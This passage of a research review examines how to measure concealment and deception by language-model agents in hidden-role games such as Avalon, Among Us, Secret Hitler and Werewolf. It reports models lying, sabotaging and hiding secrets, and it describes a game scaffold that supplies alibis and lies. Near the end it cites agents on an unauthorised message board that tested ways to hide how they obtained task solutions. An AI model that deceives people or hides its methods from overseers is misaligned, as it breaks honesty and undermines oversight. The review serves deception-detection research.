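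Ellawela takes this as evidence that agents recognise when the same player behaves differently in good and evil roles, but the players already know everyone's role when they write their observations. A player who has just learned that Bob was evil has good reason not to call him straightforward, however he behaved. The observations therefore show how models explain a game in hindsight, not that anyone could tell the difference during play. Asking for the observations before revealing the roles would remove this problem.

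### Does a good reputation get a player onto teams?

To test whether reputation affects play, Ellawela counted positive words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" over the first 20 games. Alice had 76 and Diana 63, while Bob had 42 and Eve 29. Over the remaining 30 games, the two players with better reputations, Alice and Diana, together got 150 places on approved missions, about 46% more than the 103 that Bob and Eve got. The difference is 38% if we leave out leaders choosing themselves.

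If reputation caused this difference, honest play in one game would have the same effect as an early success card. It would earn trust that a hidden player could exploit in a later game as evil.

The comparison doesn't establish that, however, because it doesn't control for role. Good players can expect more team places than evil ones, if only because Merlin steers the group towards them. Each player should be evil in about 12 of the last 30 games, but 9 or 15 would not be unusual. If Alice and Diana happened to be good more often, they would have received more places even if their reputations had no effect. It would be more informative to compare the places each player received only in games where that player was evil.

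It is also odd that the players had different reputations, since GPT-5.1 played all five. Luck in the first 20 games may explain part of this, because players who are often assigned good roles collect more positive words. The names may matter too. Cryptography textbooks use Alice and Bob for two people exchanging messages and Eve for the eavesdropper, and Eve ended up with the fewest positive words. Swapping the names halfway through would show whether trust depends on the name or on the player's record.

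By game 35, some players were warning against relying on past games. Bob said that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player was now evil. Eve suggested avoiding familiar pairs and sending a pair like Bob and Charlie instead. Ellawela sees an arms race in which players first use reputations, then warn against them and finally treat such warnings as normal. The quotations fit this account, but there are no counts to support it. Bob and Eve also had the worst reputations at the 20-game mark, so they stood to gain if the group ignored their records. The advice was sound, but it would also have helped an evil player who wanted a place on the team.

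Memory may have made it somewhat harder for evil to win. Datasets B and C used the same numbers of players, with and without memory. Across all game sizes, evil won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in seven.

Ellawela's tournament tests whether a hidden player can overcome or exploit a reputation, which single games can't do. But the program reveals the roles after every game and deals new ones, so no one has to hide the same loyalty for more than five missions. A longer test would keep the same two players evil for several games and tell the others only the mission results. Those two would then need a cover story that fits the record of every game so far.

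### Searching several missions ahead

A model that decides each card separately may happen to play well over five missions, but an agent can also look ahead explicitly. *Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes such an agent. Each player makes at least 20 moves in a game of Avalon, so asking a language model about every move and its possible consequences would take too many calls. Instead, the language model writes a short Python function that estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position, and an ordinary program can run this function thousands of times.

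The agent uses the function in Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many continuations and devotes most of its simulations to the promising ones. Since the agent doesn't know everyone's role, it first draws a possible set of roles according to its current beliefs. It then chooses the move with the best results across the simulations. In principle, the search can find that playing a success card on mission 1 leads to better chances on mission 4, but only if the simulated players become more willing to approve someone after a success.

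The language model improves its function through repeated play:

1. The program picks a promising function and finds positions where its estimate differs most from the result of the search.
2. The language model reads descriptions of these positions and suggests improvements, which go into a queue of ideas.
3. The program picks an idea from the queue, and the language model rewrites a function to include it.
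4. The old and new functions play against each other. The program records the new function's win rate and credits the idea with any improvement.

To choose an idea, the program gives each one the following score:

score = average improvement so far + *c* × √(ln(total trials) / trials of this idea)

The first term favours ideas that have worked before, the second favours ideas the program has rarely tried, and *c* sets the balance between them. Because the ideas are kept separate from the functions, when an idea has helped one function, the program can reuse it in another.

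Before it speaks, Strategist also updates its beliefs from the discussion and searches for the best move, then prompts the language model for a speech that supports that move. An agent that intends to approve a team will therefore argue for it, which should prevent some of the mismatches between talk and votes in Wang and colleagues' game log. However, the agent searches again before voting, so its vote can still differ from what it argued for.

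To write its speech, the language model fills in a worksheet of questions, such as whom it suspects and how it could cast doubt on them without accusing them directly. The program also improves the worksheet, using the other players' judgments of the resulting statement. Merlin's score is the worse of two ratings, one for hiding from the evil players and one for not looking evil to the good players. These ratings cover only a single round, so the agent's training in speech rewards only immediate effects, even though the agent looks ahead when it chooses moves.

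| Opponent | Opponent's win rate in Avalon | Strategist's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in the style of AlphaGo | 30% | 38% |
| Adapted version of DeepRole | 33% | 44% |
| ReAct | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| ReCon | 38.9% | 61.1% |
| People | 36.7% | 33.3% |

The comparison with DeepRole mainly shows that Strategist needs little data. Light and colleagues gave both methods 160 games of self-play. Serrino and colleagues had trained the original DeepRole on up to 120,000 sampled situations for each of its 45 neural networks, so the version that lost was far below full strength. Strategist's lead over ReAct is small enough that it could be chance, but its lead over ReCon is more convincing. The results aren't broken down by good and evil players and don't include when evil players sabotaged, so we can't tell whether looking ahead made evil players more patient.

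### Hiding by voting unpredictably

The games against people provide more evidence about concealment. Ten graduate students with experience of Avalon each joined five Strategist agents in six-player games. The main text reports 30 games, but the appendix reports 40 and says each student played one with discussion and three without. The 30 games may therefore be those without discussion.

The students rated the agents better at concealment than an experimenter rated the students. Because different people rated each group, the gap may partly reflect how strict the raters were. The similar win rates don't settle who hid better either. When evil wins a game with four good players and two evil ones, a third of the players win. Both win rates are close to a third, so if they cover every seat, evil won nearly all the games, and the win rates are weak evidence about concealment.

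The voting records are more informative. The students' votes differed noticeably by role, which made their roles easier to guess. Strategist's votes varied less by role. As Merlin, it was told which players were good or evil, but it voted less predictably on their teams, so the Assassin had less evidence for identifying it. However, a Merlin who votes against a good team may help to block it.

Random voting is also easier to hide when nobody can ask for a reason. Strategist's results would be stronger evidence of lasting concealment if they came mainly from games where it had to explain its votes.

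### Rewards that arrive too late

A Minion who plays a success card on the first mission may not benefit until the fourth or fifth. This delay may be one reason Zhang and colleagues saw no steady improvement in their Minion when they rewarded it only for winning.

They later trained all the players on one side together, rewarding them during the game for guessing roles correctly and for moving group decisions the way they intended. In Avalon, the trained side's win rate rose from near zero to about 65–75%, although winning was not the main reward. Frequent rewards made the game easier to learn. But the reward for influence depends on what the other players do at the next step, so by itself it gives an evil player no credit for playing a success card that helps two missions later.

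## Measuring concealment separately from winning

Wins alone are weak evidence of how well a model hid its loyalty, and training only on wins teaches it little about which of its lies worked. In Avalon, evil can win because the good players reason badly or because Merlin gives himself away, as AvalonBench's breakdown of wins showed. The rules can also favour one side so strongly that skill hardly matters.

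Among Us shows how much the rules can affect who wins. In this video game, Crewmates carry out tasks while one or more Impostors secretly kill them. The survivors meet to discuss what they saw and may vote to eject a suspect. Impostors win if they equal the Crewmates in number or if time runs out before the tasks are done. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) had each of 21 language models play both sides against itself in a version called AmongUs-X. A lone Impostor won about 7% of games, while a pair of Impostors in a six-player game won 54%. Mirakhor also paired different models and had them swap sides. In 26 of the 37 pairs, the Crewmates came out ahead whichever model played them.

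A model may also win by outlasting opponents who make mistakes. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which compares models across four games, found that rankings in Secret Mafia can reflect how well a model withstands other players' failures as much as they reflect its strategy.

### Asking the other players

The simplest way to find out whether a player's loyalty is still hidden is to ask the others. At fixed points in the game, the program asks each good player for the probability that a given player is evil, then averages the answers. Mirakhor asks before and after each meeting and calculates what the thesis calls deceptive efficacy:

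deceptive efficacy = average suspicion of the player before the discussion − average suspicion after it

A positive score means that the Crewmates suspected the Impostor less after the discussion. In Avalon, the program could ask again after the approval vote and after the mission result, which would separate the effect of talk from the effects of votes and fail cards. It should not ask Merlin, who already knows the answer. It must also ask in separate prompts and keep the answers out of the players' later prompts, or the measurement could change the game.

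These scores depend on who is answering. If the good players reason badly, any evil player will look well hidden, so comparing models fairly requires the same good players, or the same outside readers, for every evil player.

### How long a player stays hidden

The same answers show when a player is exposed. This could be defined as the first time a majority of the good players think the player is at least two-thirds likely to be evil. The threshold has to be above 50% because, in a five-player game without special roles, each good player starts out knowing only that every other player has a 50% chance of being evil.

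Some games end before anyone exposes the evil players. Leaving those games out would make concealment look worse than it was, and nobody knows how long those players would have lasted. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a study early, and their usual solution would work here:

share still hidden after mission *t* = the product, over missions 1 to *t*, of (1 − players newly exposed in that mission / players still hidden when it began)

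Each game then counts only for as long as it lasts. Suppose 60% of evil players are still hidden after the third mission. Six of these hidden players play a fourth mission, and two are exposed during it. The share still hidden falls to 60% × 4/6, or 40%. Players whose games ended after three missions aren't counted in the 4/6.

### Contradictions and disclosures

A player can escape suspicion because nobody is paying attention, so it also helps to measure mistakes directly. For contradictions between statements and votes, the rate is:

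contradiction rate = votes that conflict with the player's own earlier claims / votes to which an earlier claim applied

A claim applies until the player publicly gives a reason for changing it. Dividing by the number of opportunities accounts for the growing record. Researchers should also calculate the rate for good players at the same table, because only the difference between the two rates could help identify the evil players.

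An evil player in Avalon may vote against its stated opinion on purpose, so a contradiction between the two isn't always a mistake. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares what an agent does with what its recorded beliefs recommend, and separates harmful deviations from justified ones and from strategic ones such as misdirection. Contradictions in Avalon need a similar distinction. Gao and colleagues have not yet tested whether a program can sort large numbers of cases this way.

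Disclosures are easier to count:

disclosure rate = statements that reveal the player's side or knowledge only its role could have / all the player's statements

A statement can be counted as a disclosure if a good player who had seen the same public record could not honestly have made it. GPT-4's ratings of concealment and the speakers' own labels in WOLF both leave too much to one model's judgement. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone et al., 2026) uses a better procedure. Three judge models label the content of each message without knowing the speaker's role or how the game ended. A program with fixed rules then combines each judge's labels with the facts of the game, and the majority result counts. The three results were identical in 346 of 392 games. Three people who classified 24 of the games agreed with the program 85% of the time on average.

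In Avalon, the judges could mark whom each statement accuses or clears, and the program could check those marks against the roles and votes. A player who says almost nothing would score close to zero on both contradictions and disclosures, so the number of statements should appear next to these rates.

### Two winners with different scores

A short invented game shows how far these measures can differ from the game's result. Players A, B and C are good, D and E are evil, and there are no special roles. As before, the percentages calculated from mission results treat every pair that could still be evil as equally likely.

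1. A and E go on the first mission, and E plays a fail. A now knows that E is evil, while B and C put both A and E at 60%. E tries to sound friendly and says that A is certainly good. Since only A and E were on the team, this amounts to a confession, and all three good players raise E to 100%.
2. A, B and D go on the second mission, and D plays a fail. E's partner must have been on this team. A and B therefore put D at 50%, and C puts D at 33%. D blames B. A then lowers D to 40% and C lowers D to 20%, but B knows that the accusation is false and raises D to 60%.
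3. C now trusts D more than A or B and proposes a team of C and D. C, D and E approve it, D plays a fail, and evil has won three missions to none. The last failure proves that D is evil, but the game is over.

D votes in line with its comments on all three teams. E praises the second team and votes against it, then criticises the third and votes for it.

| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Result | won | won |
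| Average suspicion before and after the first discussion | 38%, then 33% | 73%, then 100% |
| Average suspicion before and after the second discussion | 44%, then 40% | 100%, then 100% |
| Exposed to a majority | by the final mission | in the first discussion |
| Votes that contradict the player's comments | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Disclosures | 0 of 5 statements | 1 of 5 statements |

A win rate would treat D and E as equally good at playing evil. But E won only because D stayed hidden.

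The example also shows a weakness in deceptive efficacy as a measure. Suspicion of D fell by about four points in each discussion, but the first drop happened only because E confessed, while the second happened because D blamed B. To measure D's own contribution, researchers could show outside readers the discussion with and without D's statements and compare how much they suspect D.

### Among Us ratings and the Impostors' lies

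AmongUs-X provides the largest test of whether ratings based on wins reflect deception. It covers 8,718 games with 21 models from seven families. Different models played each other in 6,798 of these games. Mirakhor gave each of the 20 models in those 6,798 games one rating as a Crewmate and another as an Impostor, both based on its win rate.

Crewmate ratings correlated strongly with the models' skill at detecting Impostors (0.81). Impostor ratings correlated only weakly with deceptive efficacy (0.22, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.42) and more strongly with a score that combines killing Crewmates and staying alive (0.47). Two more complex rating systems gave similar results. Mirakhor concludes that no rating based only on wins and losses can measure an Impostor's deception.

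The data support a weaker conclusion, because 20 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. In the games where each model played itself, the thesis's table gives a correlation of 0.65 between Impostors' win rates and their deceptive efficacy, although the text describes the relationship as flat. That figure is also hard to interpret, because a model that is bad at detecting Impostors is an easier opponent for its own Impostors.

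Deceptive efficacy was negative for all 21 models in self-play, meaning that Crewmates' suspicion of Impostors rose over an average meeting, by between 0.5 and 16.7 percentage points. Listeners who know how liars behave and weigh the evidence correctly should suspect a guilty player more after a useful discussion, and no liar can lower their average belief in the truth. A score just below zero could therefore reflect very good lying, although Mirakhor takes the negative scores to mean that Impostors won without deceiving anyone. It would help to know how much suspicion would have risen if the Impostor had said nothing.

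Mirakhor also checked whether the players' stated probabilities matched how often they were right, and found that they did closely in games between different models. But the table for this check lists only 2–6% of the judged players as Impostors. These games had at most seven players, and at least one Impostor is alive at every meeting, so the true share can't be below one in six. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the check is weak evidence that the stated beliefs are reliable.

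AmongUs-X also gives its Impostors a lot of help. After a kill, the program picks an alibi for the Impostor. At each meeting, it offers three prepared kinds of lie and makes the model rewrite statements that give away the crime. With these statement checks on, the share of Impostors' statements containing a deceptive alibi rose from 18% to 55%. The help is useful for studying whether lies persuade anyone, but it removes many of the disclosures that a test of concealment should count.

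*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) also reports, from 1,100 games of Among Us, that deception rarely improved models' win rates. The models mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies, and they equivocated more under social pressure.

### Secret Hitler, Werewolf and Avalon with people

Secret Hitler is closer to Avalon because its hidden players also take actions that others can examine later. A liberal majority plays against a fascist minority that includes one player called Hitler. Each round, the players elect a government, which chooses a policy in secret, so a fascist in office can blame a bad policy on someone else or on bad luck.

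*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) compares language models with human players of the game. Most earlier work had looked only at single false statements or choices, so the study introduces a Deception Retention Rate and follows deception from round to round. Models playing fascists failed to keep up their deception and often revealed hidden information by accident. The models' games were about 40% shorter than those between people. Step-by-step reasoning and an internal memory didn't help, and fascists' win rates were up to 23.2% lower with such techniques.

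The shorter games are consistent with early exposure, but a game can also end early because one side plays badly in other ways. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, matched expert human votes only 59.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for simple rule-based programs. That model came out in 2024, so Bauer's results may not apply to current models.

Gao and colleagues' audit of 1,080 nine-player Werewolf games shows how easily a change in win rate can be misinterpreted. In some games, a separate program calculated the probability that each player held each role and added these probabilities to the agents' prompts. In 200 matched pairs of games, the good side won 20.5% of games without the probabilities and 39.0% with them. Someone who saw only these figures would probably conclude that the good players had used the probabilities to find the werewolves.

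The recorded decisions don't support that explanation. Agents' actions directly matched the beliefs only about 21% of the time. The good side also benefited more when only the werewolves received the beliefs than when only the good players did. Gao and colleagues therefore report the improvement without claiming to know its cause. The Witch, a good player who can poison one person, may have contributed by making fewer irreversible mistakes. A similar improvement for the good side in Avalon might look like worse concealment by evil, even if the good players had only stopped making some unrelated error.

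The most relevant experiment with people in Avalon itself is *Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis. Participants played under three randomly assigned conditions that differed in the number of AI agents on the evil team. Evil teams with AI agents did far worse than all-human ones, and teams that mixed a person with an AI agent did especially badly.

If the models' poor concealment were the only cause, a team with one AI agent should have done better than a team with more. The bad results for mixed teams suggest that people and models also had trouble coordinating, which is hard when evil partners can't talk privately. Asking the good players after each mission whom they suspected would help separate the two problems.

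### Does hiding in a game predict hiding elsewhere?

Even a perfect measure of concealment in Avalon would apply to an unusual situation, in which every player expects lies and the model's prompt supplies the secret and usually an instruction to deceive. A deployed AI system with a hidden aim might instead have acquired it in training, with no instruction that mentions it.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider it unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character is trying to make anyone believe something false, since it may only be following an instruction to act a part. They also distinguish tactical deception, which depends on what the deceiver thinks others believe, from a learned response to a cue. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden, for example, may have learned only that whining works. The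 more serious, tactical kind can still occur in a game, as when a poker player bluffs.

Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation slightly and checking whether the behaviour changes. Avalon is well suited to this. Researchers could give D the same position twice, once with public votes and once with secret ones. If D rejects B's team only when others can see the vote, D is probably protecting its cover story. If D votes the same way in both versions, the vote may come from a habit or a rule in the prompt.

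In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) try to avoid several of Avalon's problems. They argue that models can draw on published strategy guides for familiar games. They also worry about the "magic circle", a term from game studies for a space where ordinary social rules don't apply. They therefore designed a new five-player game with ten themes, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company.

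At the start of each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a Cooperator or a Defector. The players then take turns playing cards from a shared hand, and the program shuffles the cards before revealing them. Defectors earn a bonus for sabotage if the Cooperators don't identify any of them. Even five Cooperators playing as well as possible would play three harmful cards in about 9% of missions, so a Defector can plausibly blame bad luck.

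Olson and colleagues tested 12 models in more than 1,000 games. The table shows how often some of them chose to cooperate. The bottom row is the simple average of all 12 models' rates.

| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance | Criminal | All ten themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 99% | 100% | 74% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 90% | 99% | 57% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 83% | 95% | 71% | 78% |
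| Gemma3-27B | 85% | 15% | 100% | 12% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 13% | 23% | 16% | 20% |
| Average of all 12 | 60% | 54% | 86% | 58% | 72% |

The theme affects how often models cooperate, but the effect depends on the model. Qwen2.5 cooperated least in the fantasy theme, as expected if a game-like setting were the main reason models choose to deceive. Gemma3-27B, however, cooperated in 85% of fantasy missions and only 15% of finance missions. A model's behaviour in the fantasy theme therefore doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in the finance theme.

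Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models are willing to act unethically. The results don't support so strong a conclusion, because the researchers chose the points to make defecting worth considering, and a model may treat the decision as a choice of strategy. They also report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best Defector, winning nearly half of its games in that role. If it played each theme about equally often, roughly nine in ten of its Defector choices came from the fantasy and criminal themes. The criminal theme reverses the usual moral roles, since the Cooperators are the ones completing a crime. Claude's success is therefore almost no evidence of how well it would deceive people in a hospital or an insurance company.

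Casey and colleagues assign no deceptive role. In their game, four agents choose among four rooms, and only one agent knows which room is deadly. The other rooms contain food, which is worth most to an agent that doesn't share it. The informed agent can get the top score either by keeping its secret or by warning the others and agreeing with them on a room it can have to itself.

Across eight recent models, the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 games. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. This definition of deception is broad and includes staying silent. Many agents went further and proposed the deadly room to someone else, but only one game had a false statement about a room or about what the agent knew as its main deception. Results were again a poor guide to behaviour, since the informed agent got a food room to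 itself in 91% of games, with little difference between honest and deceptive agents.

Casey and colleagues then told all the agents that one of them knew the deadly room, without saying which agent it was. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, and in Claude Opus 5 it dropped from 100% to 18%. The number of games in the false-statement category rose from 1 to 42, mostly because informed agents denied knowing anything. So models hide a secret differently when others know that somebody has one. Avalon players always know that somebody has a hidden loyalty, so the game is a poor guide to groups where nobody suspects one.

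These objections apply mainly to using Avalon to predict whether a model would choose to deceive. The game is better at testing whether a model can hide its side when it has a reason to. Researchers can repeat the same position as often as they like, and successful deception harms nobody. Smith and colleagues regard the shortage of reliably labelled examples as the main obstacle to building deception detectors. In Avalon, researchers know for certain which side each player is on, though not what the model intends.

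There is also some evidence that honesty carries over between games and other settings. Casey and colleagues applied two methods for making models more honest to Qwen3.6-27B, both developed on questions that require a model to report on itself. The model's rate of deception in the room game fell from 86% to 0% with the strongest version of one method and to 6% with the other. Casey and colleagues expect the tendencies they measured to matter wherever agents have similar incentives and private information. But this test covers only one model, and it shows that training outside a game can affect behaviour in it, not that a model's behaviour in a game predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

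Casey and colleagues acknowledge that a model may care less about consequences if it thinks it is playing a game. When they told the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5 changed much, from 100% deceptive to 76%. The other models may have been indifferent to the harm, or they may not have believed that anyone could really die.

Records of real deployments could help show how far results from the game apply outside it. Casey and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of about 1,200 agents that coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Some of them tested ways to hide how they had obtained their solutions to tasks. Researchers can't go back and ask the other agents what they suspected at each point, but they could count disclosures and contradictions in such logs and compare the rates with those of the same models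 in Avalon.
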